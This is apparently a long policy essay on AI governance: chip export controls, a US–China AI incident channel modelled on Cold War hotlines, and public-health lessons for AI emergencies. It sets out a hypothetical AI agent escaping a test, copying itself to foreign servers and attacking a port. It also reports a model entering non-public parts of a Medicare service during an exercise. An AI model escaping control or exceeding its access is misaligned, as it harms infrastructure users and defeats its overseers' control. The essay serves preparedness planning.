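The first American controls, of 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. They also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, which lets Washington regulate exports from factories in Taiwan. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection-speed test that Nvidia had designed chips to avoid, and the bureau extended the licence requirement to more countries.

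In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into close allies, embargoed countries and everyone else, and limited how many chips most countries could buy. Buyers who accepted safety and security measures would get access to large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country still need a licence under an older requirement, which guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this May. A Chinese firm therefore cannot escape the controls just by opening a Malaysian subsidiary.

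Another rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, lasted only weeks before the administration suspended it for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reopened part of the Chinese market by having officials judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip there case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

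The United States approved AI chip sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November and that Nvidia had stopped shipping more.

The newest rule, from 16 November 2026, covers chips outside China that Chinese companies can rent over the internet, for example in Malaysia. Controls on physical exports had done little to stop this. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries must now identify their end users. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce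 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies, shows how trade policy can slow enforcement. Megaspeed is under investigation for diverting chips to China, and the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. When the treasury secretary complained this November that restrictions had come late, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have been avoiding a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

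Several bills in Congress would tighten the system further. One would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and another would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia also plans to require tracking for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

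One way to verify a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so a signed reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Hong Kong. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be busy. This check would have exposed the Super Micro replicas, which had no working chips to sign a reply. It would not stop remote rental, because a chip in Malaysia would pass the check regardless of who was using it.

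### Small data centres and a short lag

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Inner Mongolia site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier and Bye work. Epoch AI estimates computing capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

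Yet Chinese models are close behind American ones. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January.

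These figures are more consistent than they seem, because a large gap in computing power can mean a short lag in time when the whole field is moving fast. Suppose that each year the computing power behind leading models grows fivefold and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive. Effective computing power then grows fifteenfold a year. A developer with half as much as the leader would be about three months behind, and one with 7 per cent would be about a year behind. So even if Horinger were the best that Chinese companies could use, the expected lag would be only about a year.

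Chinese companies are also renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad this year, twelve times the capacity of Horinger, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through foreign data centres, which played a vital role in training Kimi K3, the predecessor of Raschka's leading model. Parekh (2026), citing reporting by The Information in the newsletter *AI*, adds smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chip controls do not restrict distillation, which lets a follower benefit from computing that somebody else has paid for.

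The three-month figure may also understate how far behind the Chinese models are. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. A company's chips also limit how many copies of a model it can run and how many experiments its researchers can try, and benchmark scores don't measure either.

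On this evidence, the controls have kept Chinese companies short of chips, but the companies are still not far from the frontier. It is harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused. Beijing held up the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would provide about seven times Horinger's computing power. But China's chipmakers would be stronger if they could buy the best foreign machines, so the earlier controls on equipment probably matter a good deal.

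The new rule on remote access will be a better test, because it targets the route that Chinese developers had come to rely on. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. Researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese company, estimated in October that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. That would be a real gain for the United States, although nuclear suppliers usually hoped to delay a bomb by years.

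### Access in exchange for safety

So far the United States has used the controls mainly to compete with China. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes also using them to make AI safer. The United States and its democratic allies would make three commitments: to regulate their own most advanced AI, to share its benefits widely, and to keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that stay outside the arrangement. Those countries could get access by accepting the same safety rules.

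Nuclear suppliers have long attached similar conditions to their exports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including those that didn't involve the supplier. An equivalent rule for AI would require a country buying chips to apply safety rules to every large model it trains, including those trained on chips from elsewhere.

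That bargain works partly because reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier keeps some influence after the sale. Chips keep working without further supplies from their maker. In this respect they resemble the research reactor that Canada supplied to India, which ran until 2010, more than three decades after Canada cut off nuclear cooperation over India's 1974 test. A chip supplier can refuse to sell the next generation, which would hurt the buyer because chips improve so quickly. But the refusal would take a year or two to have much effect, which may be too slow for AI. Developers could also keep using models they had already trained.

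The United States has tried parts of this exchange. Since October 2024, foreign data centres have been able to apply for advance approval, which lets American exporters ship to them without a licence for each sale. The host government must give assurances that the technology will be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). CNAS (2025) recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on comparable terms. These conditions protect the chips from theft and diversion but do not require anyone to test the models trained on them. In return for H200 sales to China, Washington charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States and does not seem to have asked for any commitment on AI safety.

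Adding one would be the simplest way to test whether Chips for Peace can work. Like nuclear supply, Chips for Peace would also need inspectors or another way to check that buyers keep their promises.

### Fairness, substitutes and lost sales

The most basic objection, which Hatz applies to any scheme run by a club of technologically advanced states, is that it divides countries into haves and have-nots. O'Keefe answers that members would share the benefits and outsiders could join. That is a fair answer if the conditions for joining are clear and any country can meet them. But American rules currently depend largely on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer could adopt the strictest safety tests in the world and still not qualify for the best chips.

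Another objection is that refusing to sell a technology gives the buyer a reason to make its own. India and Pakistan both built up their nuclear industries under embargo, and Beijing is now pushing its companies towards Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But Huawei's output is still small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is especially short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

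Selling China more American chips would not necessarily stop its effort to make its own, since Beijing limited H200 imports when it could have had them. The sales would, however, give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would provide more AI computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The argument about substitutes is therefore stronger over ten years than over three, and its weight should depend on when transformative AI arrives.

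Controls also cost chip companies money. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter before it stopped selling them, and companies that lose such sales have less to spend on research. These losses matter less while other customers will buy every chip Nvidia can make. The Carnegie Endowment warns that strict controls on the rest of the world could shut American companies out of major markets and slow AI development, while very loose ones would let large-scale smuggling continue. It favours sorting countries into tiers, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland, and using chips to win agreements from countries that have not taken sides.

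Nuclear suppliers reduced the commercial cost by all applying the same conditions, so a company that turned down a buyer was less likely to lose the order to a competitor. Suppliers still relaxed the conditions when they had enough commercial and diplomatic reason to. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from the requirement it had adopted in 1992, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American, French and Russian companies all hoped to sell India reactors.

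## Do crisis hotlines and notification rules carry over?

A crisis channel needs much less agreement between rivals than inspections or export controls, which have to deal with governments that might cheat. The rivals only have to prefer that an accident doesn't turn into a war or an epidemic. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for AI. The idea comes from the Cold War, but there is no public sign that either government has used the people or procedures of the older channels.

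### How the older channels work

| Channel | Trigger | Operator | Deadline | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Any emergency, as either leader judges it | Round-the-clock crews at the Pentagon and in Moscow | None | Leaders have used it in several crises since 1967 |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained nuclear incident or a warning-system alarm that could start a war | The hotline crews | Immediately | No publicly known emergency notice |
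| Incidents-at-sea agreement, 1972 | Dangerous encounters between warships or aircraft | Captains and naval attachés | Three to five days' notice of hazardous exercises | Fewer incidents, with regular reviews |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in arms control agreements, such as missile launches | The State Department and the Russian defence ministry | Varies; at least 24 hours before a missile launch | Tens of thousands of routine notices |
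| International Health Regulations, 2005 version | An outbreak that meets two of four criteria | A national office in each country, on call at all times | 24 hours after assessment | The WHO declared eight international emergencies from 2009 to 2024 |

Each side writes its hotline messages in its own language, and the crews exchange test messages every hour. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, President Johnson and Soviet Premier Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, a US carrier sent aircraft towards it. Soviet officers could see the planes but had no other way of knowing their purpose, so the White House used the hotline to explain it to Moscow.

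Under the accidents agreement, each side must also try to make its own stray weapon harmless. The agreement's record is less encouraging. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers recognised the mistake within minutes, but Washington does not seem to have told Moscow, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter after the story reached the press. American officials could argue that the agreement didn't apply because there were no missiles. An embarrassed government will usually find an argument like this if the agreement is vague about when it must notify the other side.

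The incidents-at-sea agreement set practical rules for captains, such as not simulating attacks on each other's ships. By one common estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974. Officers from the two navies also met regularly to review complaints, so captains could expect to have to explain reckless behavior.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers mostly handle routine messages in fixed formats. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and both governments stopped most of these notices that year, so few were still being sent when the treaty expired in February 2026. A separate 1988 agreement covers notices of missile launches, and Russia said it would keep observing that agreement.

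In 2013 the United States and Russia also agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this arrangement in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Nobody can show that the warning had any effect. Still, the two governments applied centres created for missiles to a software problem without a new treaty, which is the best evidence that a nuclear channel could be extended to AI.

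The WHO's rules are the most useful on when to send an alert. Once a report reaches the national level, officials have 48 hours to assess whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. It must report a few diseases, including smallpox, regardless of the answers.

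### Unanswered calls and late reports

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin waited nearly a week to take President Clinton's call. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, and for about twelve hours the American ambassador could not reach any senior Chinese official. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary.

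The equipment worked each time. Chinese officers generally cannot discuss an incident until the leadership has settled its position, which may take longer than the crisis allows. Chinese officials have also argued that safety arrangements encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast. That objection hardly applies to warnings about a runaway AI agent, but the officers' need to wait for the leadership would be just as serious a problem.

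Outbreak reporting can fail at an earlier stage, because a government may not send a report at all. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a notification by Beijing. It asked for details the next day and got a reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus about a week before a Shanghai team published the genome on 11 January. The regulations had partly anticipated this problem by letting the WHO follow up unofficial reports and requiring governments to reply within 24 hours. A hotline between two governments has no third party to do this, so each government would need a clear right to question the other without waiting for an alert.

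### What Washington and Beijing agreed

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in earlier AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

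This year the US Treasury took over the AI talks with China. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the coming talks as the first between the two governments devoted exclusively to AI in President Trump's second term. On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips.

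Bessent told CNBC he wanted protocols to give both countries a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that he also blamed OpenAI's management, not its agents, for the Hugging Face breach, and said the laboratories could slow down at any time.

Both governments published the results of Xi Jinping's state visit on 26 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

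The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes nearly the same terms from it, except that the next exchange was due "by" November. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Neither text defines "incident". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

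Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

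Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue. The new Board of Trade, which the two countries also agreed on this year, did hold its first meeting, by video on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without announcing it, but neither government seems to have reported the exchange they promised for November. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami this month.

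### Trade officials and a Cold War idea

On the public evidence, the US and Chinese governments have copied the idea of a hotline and little else. Trade and finance officials negotiated the channel, and neither government has named an office to run it. No public account mentions arms control staff, the State Department's risk reduction centre or its message formats. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

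Specialists with a nuclear background have contributed from outside. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about Cold War crisis contacts and warned that without shared criteria for alerts, one government could misread a technical failure as an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. They write for the Institute for Security and Technology, which also has projects on crisis communications and on AI in nuclear command systems. A funder of this work has helped inform the debate, but there is no evidence yet that the work influenced the agreement.

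Habits of cooperation did help, but governments did not need a nuclear institution to form them, which weakens the argument from habit. Bessent and He had a working relationship from tariff talks. The Chinese Commerce Ministry counts the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations, which were then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

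A channel that depends on trade talks could also fail along with them. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Trade officials also cannot judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results, leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose much of it.

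In September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This plan is closer to the nuclear precedents, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) treats it as distinct from the AI channel. If an escaped AI agent reached a military network, officials would have to know which of the two to use.

### An escaped agent

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company. It copies itself to rented servers, some of them in China, and begins breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers trace the intrusion to an American address, so it looks to them like an American cyberattack.

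If an AI agent goes missing from an American company, the American government might not know about it at first. The nuclear agreements cover weapons that the armed forces own, so the officers who discover a problem already work for the government that has to report it. An AI company would have to notice that the agent is missing and then tell the government. Congress has passed no frontier AI law that would set a deadline for doing so, and the company's lawyers may want to wait until they know more.

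Officials then have to decide whether to send an alert. The WHO's four questions would work with little change if the last one became "Could the other government mistake the event for an attack?" In the port case, the answer to all four is yes. A harder case happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The event was unusual and crossed a border, so it would pass a test that requires two yes answers, but it might not count as a national security event under Bessent's proposal. If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, an American duty officer would currently have to guess whether to send an alert.

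The alert should go out before anyone understands the incident fully. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl, is a good guide to its contents. It requires the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely development and the protective measures under way. An alert for the port case could combine these with parts of the other designs:

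| Part of the alert | What it might contain | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Escape from a test site in Virginia at about 21:00; first activity in China at 23:40 | Nuclear accident convention |
| Origin | An unreleased AI agent that no American agency sent or controls | 1971 accidents agreement |
| How to recognise it | Server addresses, stolen accounts and the pattern of its traffic | WHO case definitions |
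| Action under way | The company has shut down its own copies; American teams will not enter Chinese networks | The *Liberty* message of 1967 |
| Request | Disconnect two listed servers and keep their logs | None of the nuclear channels |
| What is unknown | The number of copies, and whether the agent has more stolen passwords | WHO follow-up reports |
| Next message | Within two hours, from a duty officer with authority to answer questions | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |

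The request matters because the 1971 rule, under which the owner makes a stray weapon harmless, does not work for copies on Chinese servers. If American teams broke in to delete the copies, they would be carrying out the cyberattack that Beijing already suspected. China would have to switch the servers off itself, so its duty officer needs to be able to reach a data centre at night, as well as someone in the leadership.

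Beijing would also have to believe the alert. Radar can show where a missile is heading, but a Chinese analyst could not easily tell an escaped agent from one that an American intelligence agency had released. A government could also send a false alert to cover a real attack. The list of server addresses would help, since Chinese engineers could check it against their own records within minutes. But the agent may be exploiting a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and a full description of the flaw would help China protect the port while also giving its hackers a new way to attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Most of the alert could be shared on those terms, but the port's operators might most need the details of the flaw.

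These problems are easier to work out before a crisis. The hotline's hourly tests and the risk reduction centres' routine notices gave staff practice communicating with their counterparts. Washington and Beijing could begin the same way, by exchanging test messages and rehearsing their response to a fictional AI escape. A rehearsal would reveal no secrets, and it would quickly show whether anyone in Beijing had permission to answer.

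## Does public-health and state capacity carry over?

A warning about an AI incident helps only if somebody can act on it, and much of the work would fall to people with no expertise in AI. Suppose AI agents break into the computers that run a region's power grid and hospitals, and the power stays off for two weeks. Security specialists would have to get the agents out, and engineers would have to restart the grid. Meanwhile, water pumps would stop, insulin would spoil and people on home ventilators would need to move somewhere with power.

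In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the spread of AI through American infrastructure to the way utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyber threats they still struggle with. They expect AI to replace human staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when a system fails.

### What would help in a blackout

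Health agencies have some capacity that works mainly against disease, such as vaccines, and some that would be useful in almost any emergency, such as drivers, vehicles and a person in charge.

| Public-health capacity | Type | Use in a two-week blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Disease-specific | Test drinking water after treatment plants stop |
| Vaccines and drug stockpiles | Disease-specific | Very little, unless an outbreak follows |
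| Disease surveillance | Disease-specific | Spot stomach infections, or carbon monoxide poisoning from generators |
| Emergency operations centre | General | Put every agency under one manager with one list of tasks |
| Logistics | General | Deliver fuel, water and medicines |
| Public communication | General | Tell people which hospitals are open and which messages are fake |
| Surge staff | General | Visit people at home who depend on electrical equipment |
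| Legal powers | Partly general | Take over buildings and vehicles, but probably not shut down a data centre |

Health workers could keep people alive while the engineers worked, but they could not shorten the blackout. General capacity also relies on phones and the internet, which might be down. An emergency centre that had practised only for epidemics could be unable to reach its staff.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand AI risks, and score cyberattacks separately from chemical and biological attacks. For cyberattacks, they would count security professionals and check how quickly organisations install fixes. For biological attacks, they would look at medical stockpiles and trained responders. The indicators that apply to both are mostly background conditions, such as national income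 and how well the state functions. When they applied the framework to Australia, they could use an existing index of health security but found no cybersecurity index with enough detail. A government would therefore learn little about its readiness for a cyberattack from a good health security score.

### From polio to Ebola

On 20 July 2014 a traveller with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people, and potentially exposed 72 others at the airport and a private hospital. His doctors first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola, isolated him and had him tested. On 23 July the Nigerian government opened an emergency centre to run the response.

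Nigeria could set up an Ebola emergency operations centre quickly because it already had one for polio. Since October 2012, government agencies and their foreign partners had worked on polio eradication under a single manager, with shared data and a named person responsible for each task. The polio centre's deputy manager took charge of the Ebola centre and brought staff from the polio centre. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) reports that the government chose the Ebola centre's manager for experience and competence rather than rank.

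Much of the rest also came from polio work, as Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*. The WHO sent 25 polio workers from unaffected states, and polio logisticians managed the vehicles. People who were used to searching villages for paralysed children now searched for anyone who had been in contact with an Ebola patient. They reported by mobile phone, which Nigeria's polio programme had already used to track vaccination teams in the north.

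Nigeria had 20 Ebola cases and eight deaths. Health workers identified 892 contacts and lost track of only one, and by late September they had made about 18,500 visits to check for symptoms. The WHO declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October, after 93 days. The same epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

That comparison overstates the polio centre's contribution. Nigeria had a single imported case and recognised it within days, while the virus had spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it. According to *Ebola in West Africa*, an account by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Nigeria also had 40 doctors from a CDC-supported training programme and a laboratory in Lagos that could confirm Ebola. Most of the people who credit the polio centre worked for organisations that ran the response. Still, a new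 team probably could not have hired, trained and equipped more than 150 contact tracers as fast.

The polio programme could not supply everything the Ebola response needed. Money arrived slowly, and Nigerian health workers were at first unwilling to staff the isolation ward because nobody had trained them to treat Ebola safely. Frightened people drank a lot of salt water after hearing that it would protect them. Polio and Ebola are also similar problems, since both require staff to find particular people and persuade them to cooperate. The centre's staff went on to help with other outbreaks until 2019, according to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*. In a blackout, the staff could organise engineers but would not know whether the engineers' advice was good.

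### What SARS and MERS left behind

South Korea learned from an outbreak it had handled badly. In 2015 one traveller brought in MERS, a coronavirus that spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Afterwards, parliament let regulators authorise unapproved tests in an emergency and gave health officials access to phone locations and card payments to trace contacts. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, officials met test manufacturers within a week of the first case and authorised a test on 4 February. In the United States, the CDC's own test kits were faulty, and regulators did not let most other laboratories use theirs until the end of February.

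Taiwan set up a permanent command centre after the SARS epidemic of 2003. On 31 December 2019, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Taiwan recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

Experience with an earlier epidemic did not protect every country, and its protection did not always last through the pandemic. SARS killed 299 people in Hong Kong, which then kept COVID-19 largely out for two years. But too few of its older residents were vaccinated, and about 9,000 people died within a few months in early 2022. Japan and New Zealand kept deaths low with almost no experience of SARS or MERS. Having faced those diseases probably helped countries most with the early steps that COVID-19 also required, such as testing, tracing and border checks.

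The Korean law, written only after 38 people had died, is the most useful part of this history for AI. Its powers over tests and phone records would help little against a runaway agent, but a parliament could copy the idea of settling emergency powers in advance. It could decide which official may order a cloud company to disconnect a customer, on what evidence and for how long.

### Preparedness on paper

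In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that originally focused on nuclear weapons, helped produce it. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both later had far higher death rates from COVID-19 than South Korea or Japan.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' preparedness scores with their recorded COVID-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was weak and positive (0.31), so countries with higher preparedness scores tended to record slightly more deaths per person.

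Recorded deaths can make a better-prepared country look worse because it may count more of its deaths. If two countries each lose 10,000 people, and the better-prepared one records 8,000 of the deaths while the other records 2,000, the better-prepared country seems to have done four times as badly. Infection counts had a similar problem. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that, after adjusting for national income, each 10 per cent increase in a country's preparedness score was associated with a 15 per cent increase in the share of infections it recorded.

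Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They estimated true infections and deaths, partly from excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal period), and adjusted for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as altitude, season and the age of the population. They then tested whether the remaining differences correlated with preparedness scores, health-care capacity, trust or other social and political conditions.

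Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. But countries where more people trusted the government, or said that most people can be trusted, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40 per cent. Trust had no association with the share of infected people who died, which makes sense if trust mainly makes people more willing to keep their distance and isolate.

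The study cannot show that trust caused the difference, because it compares whole countries, and trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and inequality. Some trust figures were missing, and where governments test few people or register few deaths, the infection estimates depend heavily on the model. The preparedness scores were also designed to help governments find gaps in their own systems, not for this kind of comparison.

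A later study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found a more favourable result for the index. It avoided much of the reporting problem by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when the study looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, so the index was probably measuring national wealth and institutions more than preparation for epidemics. Of its six parts, only early detection and "risk environment", which covers things like political stability and infrastructure, were clearly associated with fewer deaths. The study is also a weaker test of prediction because it used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out almost two years into the pandemic.

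These studies show that a list of plans and facilities is poor evidence that a country will cope, though not that laboratories or emergency centres are useless. An index of AI readiness could easily have the same fault. A funder would learn more by asking when an emergency centre last handled a real crisis.

Public trust would matter in an AI emergency too, especially if people could not tell real official messages from fake ones. Bollyky and colleagues think governments can build trust, and cite Liberia, where health officials trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to look for Ebola cases. But people who trust a health ministry's advice about a vaccine may not trust its advice about a cyberattack.

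### Cyberattacks and AI plans

There are few documented cases of health agencies using their emergency systems in a crisis that was not about health, and no clear case involves AI acting on its own. The closest is probably the WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017, in which a self-spreading program locked computers around the world and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts. The health service used its plans for major incidents and concentrated on keeping emergency care open. But it had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack, so at first it was unclear who was in charge, and staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp on their own phones. A security researcher slowed the attack that evening by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread.

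General emergency laws have also been useful. In May 2022, about three weeks after criminals began disabling government computers, Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency under the same law the country had used for storms and COVID-19.

China has gone further than most countries in putting AI into its general emergency plans. It rebuilt its emergency system after SARS, and a national law now divides the response to any disaster into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor. Later that year a standards committee issued a guide for generative AI providers, with four levels of severity and the same four phases. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) consider this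 a good foundation but note that China's AI rules mainly deal with harmful content and security rather than catastrophes.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the United States set up an AI emergency unit, write plans for particular scenarios and hold regular drills. The paper drew on pandemic preparedness as well as counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, and pointed out that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. In one of its scenarios, employees of an AI company see that a model is becoming dangerous but do not know whom in the government to tell, whereas the Lagos doctors who suspected Ebola had local health authorities to call.

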